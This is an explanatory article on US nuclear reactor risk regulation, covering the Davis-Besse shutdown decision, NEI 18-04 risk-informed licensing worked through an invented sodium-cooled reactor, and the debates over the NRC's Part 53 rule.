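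NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The agency had issued only one such order to an operating plant before, in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. Instead of issuing the order, the NRC agreed with the plant's operator on a shutdown in mid-February. It argued that the probability of an accident in the extra weeks was relatively low, and used a PRA calculation to support that.

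The plant shut down on February 16, 2002. Workers found three cracked nozzles, about as many as the NRC staff's analysis had predicted. They also removed some 900 pounds of boric acid deposits from the lid, and on March 7 they discovered that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the full thickness of the carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining remained, less than a third of an inch thick. It was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

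If the lining had burst, the emergency cooling systems would have had to work. Jan Strassma, an NRC spokesman, told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that the systems could have kept the reactor safe, though it would have been a significant challenge. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that, according to an NRC report from the previous year, such systems would fail at 82 percent of US plants. The precursor program's later analysis of Davis-Besse gave his concern some support. It considered the cavity, the cracked nozzles, debris that could have clogged the emergency cooling water's intake, and weaknesses in the high-pressure pumps. It estimated that these problems added about 6 × 10⁻³ to the probability of core damage over the year before the shutdown, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

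*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticized the NRC's decision to wait. The NRC staff had no guidance for deciding whether to shut down a plant, so they borrowed the safety principles and risk limits for license amendments. They first judged that several of the principles were not met, then allowed the delay without showing how that had changed, and took more than a year to give a rationale. GAO's consultants, who included Thomas Pigford of the Three Mile Island commission, found that the risk estimate was too low and lacked an uncertainty analysis. They thought the uncertainty would have been large enough to make the estimate of questionable value. Even this low estimate was above the level that the NRC generally accepts.

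Part of the trouble is that the limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174 are yearly rates for lasting changes, whereas the delay ran 47 days past the deadline. Suppose the cracks had raised CDF by 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, five times the largest increase the NRC normally considers. Over 47 days, that adds only about 6 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. The same risk looks unacceptable as a yearly rate but modest as a total over the delay, and someone who wants to approve the delay can quote the total. The NRC later drew a clearer line between temporary and permanent extensions in its separate guidance on repair times, according to its *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021).

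The estimate also left out the hole in the lid, which nobody had modeled. The staff had modeled cracked nozzles, and they were about right on the cracks. Resident inspectors had known of acid deposits on the lid and of air monitors clogged with them, and in 2000 someone had shown one inspector a photograph of rust and acid on the lid. GAO found that the inspectors did not recognize what these signs meant and did not fully report them. Meanwhile the NRC kept rating FirstEnergy a good performer, and so inspected it less.

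In a December 2002 report, the NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven much of the decision, and that the staff had in effect demanded proof of danger before acting. A second report, in October 2003, covered the NRC's oversight of the acid leaks during the 2000 refueling shutdown.

The NRC objected to GAO's account in a May 2004 letter, saying that the draft was not balanced and ignored how heavily a regulator must rely on owners for complete and accurate information. The NRC had a point, because FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later accepted a $28 million penalty over false statements to the agency about its inspections of the lid.

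Defenders of risk-informed regulation can also reply that the staff misapplied the guide, and the evidence supports them. The guide was written for owners' requests to change a license, the risk estimate was above its limits, and the staff themselves had judged that several of its principles were not met. Monitoring, another of the principles, could not have worked either, because FirstEnergy was asking to postpone the inspection that would have shown the condition of the lid. The antinuclear group NIRS published a harsher critique, which accused the NRC of "knowingly and deliberately" violating its own safety policies.

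But the reply does not fully rule out a flaw in the guide. GAO noted that the guide lists safety factors but gives no instructions for weighing them, so staff under pressure could reach the answer they want. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

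## How can a new kind of reactor get credit for its safety features?

The relief that existing US plants receive depends on their core damage frequency (CDF). This measure suits reactors with solid fuel in metal tubes, cooled by ordinary water. If the cooling fails, the tubes burst and the fuel melts, so analysts can count the sequences that end this way. Some newer designs have no such clear endpoint. In many molten salt reactors, the fuel is already liquid during normal operation. High-temperature gas-cooled reactors use coated fuel particles about a millimeter across, each with its own layers of carbon and ceramic. In an accident, a few particles might leak while millions of others stayed intact.

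The CDF benchmark also rests on an assumption about how much harm core damage does, so the Nuclear Innovation Alliance describes such benchmarks as surrogate risk measures for light-water reactors. A reactor with a hundredth as much radioactive material could have core damage far more often and pose the same risk. A molten salt reactor could also release radioactive gas from its waste-processing system while the core stayed intact, and its CDF would not include that accident.

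A project led by utilities, with some funding from the Department of Energy, developed an alternative for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. The Nuclear Energy Institute published it as NEI 18-04, and in June 2020 the NRC endorsed a revised version, *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), in Regulatory Guide 1.233. Designers using this method estimate how often each accident sequence would happen and the radiation dose it would cause at the site boundary over 30 days. Both quantities mean the same thing for every type of reactor. The method works under the NRC's older licensing rules, which remain available alongside Part 53, the 2026 rule for new plants.

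### Sorting accidents by frequency

Designers first draw up a provisional list of events from engineering judgment and experience with other reactors. They also examine how each component could fail. Then they build a PRA and expand it as the design develops. NEI argues that only a PRA can systematically find the accidents specific to a new design, because the NRC's standard lists of events describe light-water reactors. Designers use the PRA to help write the new reactor's licensing basis, whereas owners of existing plants use one to change the basis they already have.

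The designers group similar sequences into families, add up the frequencies within each family, and sort the families into three categories:

| Category | Mean frequency per plant-year | Target dose at the site boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | 10⁻² or more | 1 rem down from a frequency of 10⁻¹, and less for more frequent events |
| Design basis event | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | Rises from 1 to 25 rem as the frequency falls |
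| Beyond design basis event | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | Rises from 25 to 750 rem as the frequency falls |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and natural background radiation gives a person about 0.3 rem a year. The 1 rem figure comes from federal guidance on when to protect the public in an emergency, and the 25 rem figure comes from the NRC's limit for design-basis accidents. The last point on the scale pairs 750 rem, which is usually fatal, with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. That frequency is also the NRC's objective for the risk of prompt death, so the point roughly matches the objective, although the staff say it is not meant to represent it directly.

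Straight lines between these points on a logarithmic chart form the frequency-consequence target. The target becomes stricter as accidents get worse, so a rare large release must contribute less to the average dose than a frequent small one. Multiplying frequency by dose gives 10 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year at a frequency of 10⁻², 2.5 at 10⁻⁴, and less than 0.4 at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Frequencies are per plant-year, and a plant may contain several reactors. If each of a plant's four identical reactors has an accident once in 1,000 years, the family's frequency is 4 × 10⁻³ per plant-year.

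Designers sort families by mean frequency, but uncertainty can put a family in two categories. If the mean is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the 95th percentile is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, they evaluate the family both as a design basis event and as one beyond the design basis. If even the 95th percentile is below 5 × 10⁻⁷, they remove the family from the list but keep it in the PRA to look for "cliff edges", where a small change in conditions makes an accident suddenly much worse.

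The NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020) endorses the method without significant exceptions, but cautions that the lowest frequency is not a "hard-and-fast cutoff" and that the target is not a regulatory limit. Designers and reviewers should first examine any event family that falls beyond the target.

### One sequence with and without passive cooling

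A hypothetical sodium-cooled reactor loses its normal cooling 0.05 times a year, and its powered backup fails 2 percent of the time. In the first version of the design, nothing else can remove the heat, so if both fail, the fuel overheats and a person at the site boundary would receive 100 rem. In the second version, outside air also flows through ducts around the reactor vessel and carries off the heat without pumps or electricity. The designers estimate that this passive cooling fails once in 1,000 demands.

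| Design | What happens after normal cooling stops | Frequency per year | Dose | Target dose at that frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without air cooling | Powered backup fails | 0.05 × 0.02 = 10⁻³ | 100 rem | 5 rem |
| With air cooling | Powered backup fails, air cooling works | about 10⁻³ | No release | 5 rem |
| With air cooling | Both fail | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ | 100 rem | about 480 rem |

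Without the ducts, the dose is 20 times the target. The ducts make a release of the same size a thousand times less frequent, and at that lower frequency the dose is well within the target.

Next come three limits on the plant as a whole:

- The total frequency of events that give more than 100 millirem at the site boundary should not exceed one a year.
- The average risk of early death within a mile of the site boundary must not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.
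- The average risk of fatal cancer within 10 miles must not exceed 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

The last two are the NRC's 1986 health objectives, which designers here calculate directly instead of relying on CDF.

The version without ducts could pass all three if this were its only serious accident. It exceeds 100 millirem once in 1,000 years, and few people die soon after a dose of 100 rem. Suppose the average person within 10 miles received 1 rem, which adds about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying of cancer. The cancer risk would then be 10⁻³ × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, a quarter of the limit. Checking the accident against the frequency-consequence target therefore reveals a weakness that the totals would not show. The totals are still useful for identifying a plant with many moderate accidents that each look acceptable alone.

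### Which reliability claim earns the credit?

At a dose of 100 rem, the target allows a frequency of about 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Since normal cooling stops 0.05 times a year, the powered backup and the air ducts may fail together in no more than this share of cases:

1.15 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.05 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁴

If the powered backup fails 2 percent of the time and the ducts fail independently, a duct failure rate of up to 1.15 percent would be acceptable. The estimated rate is 0.1 percent, which leaves room for error by a factor of more than ten.

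There is less room for error in the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Suppose that 1 percent of the powered system's failures come from something that also blocks the ducts, such as volcanic ash or a flood. Both systems would then fail in about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ of cases, and the frequency would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, almost at the target. The most important claim is therefore that the ducts work when the powered backup has already failed, and evidence that they work on an ordinary day is not enough to show this.

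The number of reactors matters too. If the plant had 12 of these reactors, the accident would have a frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per plant-year, slightly above the target, even with complete independence.

A designer could instead omit the ducts and try to make the powered system fail only 0.023 percent of the time. That is hard to do with redundant pumps and generators because they can fail together, like the two diesels at the invented water-cooled plant.

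### Three classes and a performance requirement

Designers then classify components by what they do in these sequences.

| Class | Which components it covers | In the invented design |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | Those the designer selects to keep design basis events within the target and design-basis accidents within 25 rem, and to keep very severe accidents rare | The air ducts |
| Non-safety-related with special treatment | Others that matter to risk or to defense in depth | The powered backup |
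| Non-safety-related with no special treatment | Everything else | A workshop crane |

The powered backup belongs in the middle class because the design needs it to stay within the target. Without it, the ducts would have to handle 0.05 demands a year, and the 100-rem accident would have a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, more than four times what the target allows. But if the ducts performed as claimed, the design would still meet the target with the backup failing up to 23 percent of the time, so the backup needs much less demanding treatment than the ducts.

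"Safety-related" does not mean the same thing here as in § 50.2, whose definition is used to sort equipment into the four classes at existing plants. Under NRC guidance, applicants have to identify any exemptions they need because of such differences. The staff also expect support equipment and necessary human actions to receive a class consistent with the function they support, even if the PRA does not model them. For example, if an operator had to open dampers to start the air flow, the classification would have to include that action.

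The design must also pass a deterministic test. For each design basis event, the designer assumes that only safety-related equipment is available and calculates the dose with conservative assumptions. The 95th percentile of that dose must be below 25 rem. At the invented plant, the ducts would have to meet this limit without the powered system.

The method does not use the single-failure criterion that applies to existing plants. The NRC staff accepted this mainly because designers examine many combinations of failures and judge defense in depth separately, and partly because the new designs have passive features. Designers who use another method must keep the criterion or justify leaving it out.

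The reliability estimate then becomes something the plant has to achieve. NEI's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024) describes how a panel sets reliability and capability targets for each component in the top two classes and uses them to choose monitoring programs and other special treatment. At the invented plant, the panel might set these:

- The powered backup fails no more than 5 percent of the time.
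- The ducts fail no more than 0.2 percent of the time.
- The ducts can remove all the heat on the hottest expected day with a quarter of their area blocked.

If both systems only just met their reliability targets, the accident's frequency would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, less than half of what the frequency-consequence target allows. The reliability targets leave that margin because both estimates are uncertain.

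The owner could check the first target by starting the powered system regularly. The second is much harder to check, because showing with 95 percent confidence that the ducts fail no more than 0.2 percent of the time would take about 1,500 tests without a failure. The owner would instead have to monitor air flow and temperature, inspect the ducts for blockages, and rely on analysis for conditions that nobody can safely create.

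### Defense in depth without a fixed design

The panel also judges whether the plant relies too heavily on any one feature. The method calls for at least two independent design or operating features for each accident family. Even if the designers could show that the ducts failed only once in a million demands, they could not rely on the ducts alone. The first version of the invented design also fails this test, because it has only the powered backup.

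The panel asks whether the list of accidents is complete, whether the PRA has missed a cliff edge, and whether the designers have dealt with shared causes such as fires and floods. The panel can respond by changing the design, the operating procedures or the class of a component. The method relies on the panel to deal with failures that nobody put in the model. However, the designer organizes the panel and is responsible for its conclusions, so the method also depends heavily on the NRC's later review. NEI concedes that designers may begin the PRA at different stages, and a panel that sees the PRA late in the design has fewer cheap ways to change the plant.

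### Functional containment

Large water-cooled reactors need strong containment buildings partly because a broken pipe can release a lot of high-pressure steam. A sodium-cooled reactor operates near atmospheric pressure, and the coated fuel particles in some gas-cooled reactors should retain most of the radioactive material. In 2018 the commission approved an approach called functional containment. Under this approach, a designer may use several barriers that together limit the release of radioactive material, such as particle coatings, coolant and a filtered building, instead of one building that holds pressure.

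The relief is large, and it depends on a calculation of how much radioactive material would escape in each accident. The NRC has set conditions for such calculations since 1993. The designer needs enough test data to understand how the reactor and fuel behave in accidents, a realistic model of how radioactive material moves through each barrier, and a set of accidents that covers severe cases and the design's uncertainties.

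Suppose a gas-cooled reactor could have an accident with a frequency of 10⁻³ a year that would give a dose of 0.5 rem at the site boundary, a tenth of the target. Nearly all of the dose comes from fuel particles that left the factory with defective coatings. If a manufacturing fault made defects ten times as common, the dose would rise to 5 rem and reach the target. The fault would also worsen every other accident. The factory's quality control would therefore be part of the containment, and a PRA that listed the particle coatings and the coolant as separate barriers would capture little of its effect.

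A conventional containment building also gives some protection against accidents that the designers did not foresee. An existing plant could not drop its containment just because its CDF is low, but a new one can be designed without a conventional building if its other barriers meet the performance criteria and the panel finds enough defense in depth. Requiring the building anyway would add the cost of protecting against pressure that some of these reactors cannot produce, but it would also make the public's safety depend less on the risk calculation.

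### Emergency zones sized by dose

Authorities normally plan for evacuation or sheltering within about 10 miles of a large US nuclear plant. A newer rule, § 50.160, lets applicants for small and advanced reactors size this planning zone from calculated doses instead. Under the interpretation in an industry draft from January 2026, which the NRC has posted, the rule allows a zone that ends at the site boundary, or no zone at all, if the dose at the boundary is at most 1 rem over four days.

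According to Regulatory Guide 1.233, designers who use NEI 18-04 are expected to start from the same list of accidents, adjusted for the rule's shorter dose period. The size of the zone can therefore depend on a reliability claim. Suppose that most of the 100 rem in the invented sodium reactor's accident arrives within four days, that the site boundary is 400 meters from the reactor, and that the dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5:

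Distance at which the dose falls to 1 rem = 400 m × 100^(1/1.5) ≈ 8.6 km

That is more than five miles. If planners gave this accident full weight, the zone would have to extend that far. If the designers claimed that the ducts failed only once in 10,000 demands, the accident's frequency would be 10⁻⁷ a year, and even an upper estimate three times higher would fall below the bottom of the list. The zone might then end at the site boundary. A tenfold change in a failure rate that nobody can test directly could decide whether thousands of people have an evacuation plan. That is a good reason for the staff not to treat 5 × 10⁻⁷ as a fixed cutoff.

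The industry draft also limits credit for operator actions. In its evaluation of earthquakes, it gives no credit for actions in the first 24 hours unless analysts show that the chance of human error is below 0.1, according to the copy on the NRC website.

### How applicants have used the method

TerraPower applied in March 2024 for a permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor near Kemmerer, Wyoming. It used NEI 18-04 to select accidents, classify components and assess defense in depth. The design includes passive air cooling around the reactor vessel and functional containment. The NRC staff completed their safety evaluation in December 2025. A Dow subsidiary also used the method in its March 2025 application to build four of X-energy's gas-cooled reactors in Texas.

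These applications test only part of the method, because a construction permit rests on a preliminary safety analysis and a company can leave some of the evidence for its final design until it applies for an operating license. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the lack of a conventional containment building at Kemmerer. The timing makes this objection more serious, since adding one would be very difficult if later tests showed that the other barriers were weaker than expected.

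The NRC staff's questions about the method concern what happens after licensing. In 2020 they made no finding on how owners should control later changes to a plant. NEI then proposed criteria for deciding which changes need the agency's approval first. The NRC's draft *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2025) would endorse those criteria with clarifications. The staff said other controls, such as a reliability assurance program, would be needed to keep non-safety-related equipment as capable and reliable as the analysis assumes. They expected to write more guidance on monitoring that equipment and keeping the PRA up to date. The powered backup at the invented plant would depend on this guidance.

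### Failure data for machines that hardly exist

For ordinary parts, such as valves and electrical breakers, analysts can start with records from existing plants or other industries. They widen the uncertainty if the new conditions are harsher, since a valve that worked well in water may not work as well in hot sodium. For novel parts, they have to combine laboratory tests, experience from older experimental reactors, physical models and expert judgment, then update the estimates as plants begin to operate.

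Tests are better at showing that a safety feature can work than at showing how often it fails. In April 1986, operators of an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho stopped its coolant pumps and, in a separate test, cut off its normal means of removing heat, with automatic shutdown disabled both times. The reactor reduced its own power and suffered no damage. The tests were strong evidence that the physics works. But two successes in two attempts, considered without other evidence, rule out only failure rates above about 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

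*OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)* (Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith, 2026) reviews recent international work on this problem. At a 2022 symposium, specialists from 28 organizations agreed that existing PRA methods remain generally usable for unusual designs. But they expected identifying initiating events to take more work, and they saw difficulties in finding data for new components and validating the computer codes. They also thought analysts might need to reassess how they estimate human error when operators have a very long time to respond. By a workshop in Paris in March 2026, experts on passive systems had shifted their focus from whether such designs are feasible to how to demonstrate their reliability. They still found gaps in the data, particularly for novel systems and those that must run for a long time.

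Common-cause failure is even harder to estimate, because analysts need records of several machines failing together. In *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches*, Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026) call the lack of such records for first-of-a-kind reactors the "zero-data problem." They estimate common-cause failures by simulating the causes, in a project funded by the Department of Energy with a contribution from the plant operator Constellation.

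They tried the approach on two emergency diesel generators, for which records exist. They modeled fatigue cracks in a small brass coupling in each generator's oil system, and the inspections and repairs that might catch or worsen them, over 40 years in 12-hour steps. For this one fault, they estimated that about 0.23 percent of failures would disable both generators, compared with 1.38 percent for all faults in the industry's data. The coupling accounted for only one of 52 recorded failures, so combining the two figures lowered the overall estimate from 1.38 to 1.36 percent.

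A new reactor would have no other 51 failures to anchor the result. If analysts simulated only this fault and used the answer for the whole machine, their estimate of the common-cause share would be one-sixth of the industry's figure, mainly because they had left out the other faults. Bui and colleagues propose testing the credibility of such simulations statistically, since direct validation data are generally unavailable. They also found that the largest source of uncertainty was the chance that workers repaired the coupling imperfectly, which mattered much more than the physics of the cracks. A new plant has no maintenance record from which to estimate that chance.

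The standards for judging these models are newer than those for water-cooled reactors. When the NRC endorsed NEI 18-04 in 2020, it had not endorsed a PRA standard for other types of reactor and planned to develop review strategies for individual applications. In 2021, the two engineering societies that wrote the standard for existing plants issued one for the new designs. That standard uses risk measures that do not depend on the technology, according to *New safety standard issued for advanced non-light water reactors* (Himmelstein, 2021). The NRC has since endorsed it for trial use, with exceptions, and NEI's 2024 guidance also calls for peer review. Peer reviewers can check whether analysts handled sparse data properly, but their review does not provide the missing operating experience.

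## What does Part 53 count as safe enough?

The applications for Kemmerer and the Texas plant use risk estimates within licensing rules that the NRC wrote mainly for water-cooled reactors. Part 53 is an alternative set of rules that applicants can choose for any type of commercial reactor. Congress called for it in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019. The commission affirmed the final version on March 25, 2026, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates. The rules took effect on April 29, the date set in the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

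Part 53 uses several requirements, rather than one number, to determine whether a plant is safe enough. Applicants must keep the dose from a set of assumed accidents below a fixed limit. For everything else, they propose their own measures of overall risk, persuade the NRC to accept them, and show enough defense in depth. The NRC (2026) wrote in its replies to public comments that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough.'"

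### The safety criteria

In eCFR's *Part 53* (2026), the fixed limit for design-basis accidents is 25 rem. It applies to a person at the edge of the land the owner controls during any two hours after a release begins, and to a person at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone while the whole radioactive cloud passes. As under NEI 18-04, analysts make conservative assumptions and rely only on safety-related equipment and approved human actions.

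One commenter objected that 25 rem can seriously harm pregnant women and children, and noted that the Environmental Protection Agency recommends sheltering or evacuation at a projected dose of 1 to 5 rem over four days. The NRC replied that it uses 25 rem as a design tool, for consistency with its other rules, and does not regard it as an acceptable dose. That is reasonable because the limit is used to test equipment under pessimistic assumptions. But it also means that the public cannot use the only fixed accident limit in the safety criteria to judge how much risk the NRC accepts.

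The criteria for all other events address that question. The rule sorts these events into anticipated, unlikely and very unlikely sequences, much like the categories in NEI 18-04, but defines them in words. An anticipated sequence is one that designers expect at least once in the plant's life. An unlikely one is "infrequent rather than rare", and a very unlikely one is rare. An event that happens about once in 50 years would be anticipated at a plant meant to run for 60 years, but perhaps not at one meant to run for 40.

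| | NEI 18-04 | Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries between event categories | 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year | Described in words |
| Test for each event or category | A target dose that depends on frequency | Criteria that the applicant defines |
| Test for the whole plant | Three limits, including the two health objectives | Metrics and objectives that the applicant proposes |
| Design-basis accidents | 25 rem | 25 rem |
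| Risk analysis | PRA | PRA, another systematic risk evaluation, or both |

The whole-plant test in § 53.220 requires "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "risk performance objectives". A metric measures the plant's total risk, such as an average neighbor's yearly chance of dying from an accident there. The objective is the limit the plant must stay within. The objectives must be acceptable to the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety", a phrase the rule does not define.

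Applicants also need defense in depth to compensate for uncertainty. The safety analysis may not rely on a single engineered design feature, human action or program, "no matter how robust". The word "engineered" appears to allow reliance on a reactor's inherent physics, such as fuel that loses power as it heats up.

The risk evaluation helps determine what else the applicant has to do. As in NEI 18-04, designers divide components into three classes, and only the safety-related class must meet the full quality-assurance rules. Plants that can limit an accident without human help may use operators who work under a general license instead of applying individually to the NRC. Applicants can also propose a site in or near a densely populated area if they compare the risks to society with the benefits.

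### PRA or another risk evaluation

The NRC staff's original draft of the rule required a PRA. Commissioner Annie Caputo, who voted on the draft, changed this to a "risk evaluation" in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo's Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*. She argued that other methods could demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, and that most applicants would combine deterministic and probabilistic methods anyway. The final rule allows a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations" or a combination.

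Supporters favor this flexibility because a company with a new type of reactor may not have the failure records that a full PRA needs, and a small, simple reactor may not justify the cost. In comments on the proposed rule, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) backed the flexibility and noted that the ADVANCE Act of 2024, another law on reactor licensing, directs the NRC to use alternatives to PRA. The Alliance also wanted the rule to allow both qualitative and numerical metrics.

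Applicants must use their chosen method to select accidents, classify components and judge defense in depth. They must also validate their computer codes for the conditions they model and update the evaluation at least every five years. These duties address some of the weaknesses of the early risk studies. But a qualitative evaluation cannot show that a neighbor's risk of early death is below 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. An applicant without a PRA would need either a bounding calculation or a different kind of objective. A bounding calculation could, for example, assume the worst release happens and show that the dose is still tiny. For a very small reactor, this could be more convincing than a PRA because it does not depend on failure rates. It would not work for a reactor whose worst release could kill people nearby.

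### Removing the single-failure criterion

Designers who use Part 53 no longer have to assume that any one component fails in addition to the accident. NRC's *Part 53*, the agency's summary page, explains that the old requirement ignores how much a component matters to risk or to the overall safety case. The agency expects risk evaluation, defense in depth and performance monitoring to cover reliability instead. It also dropped the separate assessment of a large aircraft crash because applicants already have to evaluate external hazards and security threats.

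Suppose that air can flow through the invented sodium reactor's passive cooling ducts only if a damper opens, and that the designers estimate the damper sticks 0.2 percent of the time. The single-failure criterion would require a second damper in parallel, but Part 53 would let the designers leave it out if the NRC accepted the rest of the safety case. The table compares the two designs, assuming as before that 5 percent of damper failures disable both dampers and that the ducts fail 0.1 percent of the time.

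| Frequency of the 100-rem accident, per year | Damper sticks 0.2 percent of the time | Damper sticks 2 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One damper | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two identical dampers | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Under NEI 18-04, which an applicant could still follow, the target for this accident is about 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. If the designers' estimate is right, both versions are well within the target, and the money for a second damper might do more good elsewhere. If the damper sticks ten times as often as estimated, the single-damper version is at almost twice the target, while the two-damper version still meets it.

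The old criterion therefore gives crude protection against a wrong reliability estimate, which is a serious possibility for a part with little operating history. It does not protect against ash that blocks the ducts. The NRC's reason for dropping the criterion is strongest when the applicant has a good PRA and weaker when the applicant uses a qualitative evaluation, because there may then be no reliability estimate to replace the criterion.

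### How the health objectives left the rule

The draft that NRC staff sent the commissioners in 2023 would have required new plants to meet the two quantitative health objectives from 1986 as one of several performance standards. This would have turned a general policy goal into a legal limit for each plant.

Caputo deleted the paragraph. She cited a commission policy that the safety goals apply generically, "not for plant-specific applications", and objected to setting limits based on risk numbers alone. She also argued that fixed risk limits would conflict with the agency's legal duty to consider a rule's costs unless the rule is necessary for adequate protection.

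The policy argument is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own guidance. The staff had already endorsed NEI 18-04, in which designers compare each plant with the health objectives, and Regulatory Guide 1.174 uses benchmarks derived from those objectives for individual license changes. But both are voluntary and leave the staff room for judgment. A limit in the rule would bind everyone, and an applicant whose risk estimate was slightly above it would need an exemption.

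The commissioners told the staff to take the health objectives out, and the rule the NRC proposed in October 2024 required comprehensive risk metrics instead. The NRC received 152 submissions on the proposal, which it divided into 915 comments. Some commenters wanted the metrics removed too. The Nuclear Energy Institute suggested that applicants "evaluate residual risk" as part of an integrated safety assessment, with no metric or objective in the rule. Another commenter called the metrics a "back-door" way of restoring the health objectives. The NRC kept the metrics and said they were one of many elements that together assure adequate protection.

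The NRC dropped a separate numerical threshold, which would have required owners to seek approval for a change that reduced a safety margin by a set amount. A commenter, Romney Duffey, gave the amount as 25 percent and pointed out that a firm threshold could discourage owners from building in large margins, because they would then need approval whenever they used part of them. The NRC agreed that the threshold could cause problems, revised the criterion and left the matter to guidance.

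The health objectives remain in the explanatory notice that accompanies the final rule, where the NRC discusses some metrics it would accept. Applicants can propose others, and the staff cannot reject them simply for departing from the health objectives. The staff would have to judge whether the proposed metrics provide an appropriate level of safety.

### The dispute over an undefined standard

The NRC expects the rule to make licensing faster, simpler and cheaper. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials hope to complete reviews within 18 months and possibly halve the cost of applying. *Part 53*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, supports the rule because designers no longer have to fit a new reactor into requirements written for large water-cooled ones. It compares the old approach to a law requiring every vehicle to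 have four wheels, when what matters is whether the driver can steer and stop.

But the institute's main objection is that the rule doesn't clearly define "safe enough". It expects most applicants to use established benchmarks anyway, to reduce the chance that the NRC rejects their metrics. The health objectives would then become the standard in practice without the NRC having to defend that choice. The institute also criticizes the ban on relying on a single feature. For a reactor with strong inherent safety, it argues, the ban can add layers that cost money without changing the risk.

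The first objection is stronger. Applicants deserve to know what they have to show, and the public deserves to know how much risk the agency accepts. A published number would help with both. The second objection assumes that the risk estimate is good enough to show that another layer adds nothing, but a first-of-a-kind reactor has the extra layer because the estimate may be wrong.

Duffey raised a more basic objection in comments to the NRC. He called categories based on very low frequencies arbitrary because nobody can verify such frequencies from experience. If he is right, writing 5 × 10⁻⁷ into the rule would not help much, since two applicants could use very different models and both claim to meet it. The NRC answered that the categories come from a method it had already approved, but that does not address whether anyone can check the frequencies.

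Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists makes a related criticism of the Department of Energy, which is authorizing a group of experimental reactors under its own safety directives. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, Lyman (2026) accused the department of secretly replacing hundreds of pages of detailed requirements with standards that are vague, hard to enforce and leave much to the companies. The comparison is only partial, because Part 53 went through public comment and keeps the 25 rem criterion and defense in depth. But a standard that the applicant helps to define raises the same question of how an inspector could prove a violation. According to the Breakthrough Institute, the NRC has also proposed letting applicants refer to earlier Department of Energy authorizations in their licensing reviews. A reactor that began under the directives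 Lyman criticized could then use that authorization to support a commercial license.

### Which risk should the metric measure?

The choice of metric can matter as much as the limit. The cancer objective limits the average risk to a person living within 10 miles, so it does not depend on how many people live there. With one accident in 1,000 years and a 5 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer for the average neighbor, the sodium reactor without air ducts reached a quarter of that limit, and would do so at any site.

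| People within 10 miles | Risk to the average person, per year | Cancer deaths from one accident | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 25 | 0.025 |
| 5 million | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 | 2.5 |

Total harm is a hundred times greater at the second site, but the two sites have the same result under the health objective. This mattered less when the NRC steered reactors toward thinly populated areas, but Part 53 lets applicants justify a site near a city. The siting comparison of risks and benefits should show the difference in total harm. A metric that counted total deaths, or people forced from their homes, would make the plant's safety criteria reflect it too.

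In August 2026, when the rule had been in force for nearly four months, the NRC published a draft guide on these choices, DG-1443. The notice, NRC's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), says the guide describes acceptable ways to develop both the metrics and the objectives. Comments closed on September 21, and the final version would become Regulatory Guide 1.263. Companies that applied before the draft was published would have had to choose metrics from the final rule's notice and older guidance.

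Such a guide can give applicants a predictable route without making its numbers binding. It is also easier to revise than a rule if the numbers work poorly. The drawback is that staff could change what counts as safe enough without a new rulemaking.

In 1993 the commission gave up an earlier attempt at a simple measure, a definition of a "large release" of radioactivity. According to NRC's *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* (2009), every simple definition the staff found was "several orders of magnitude more conservative" than the health objectives. The benchmarks for existing plants may also be stricter than the objectives require. Patrick White's *Risk Metrics*, a presentation for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, derives them step by step to show their pessimistic assumptions. A designer could use such an argument to propose a looser limit for a reactor with less radioactive material,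 and the reviewer would have to check every step.

### Executive Order 14300 and existing plants

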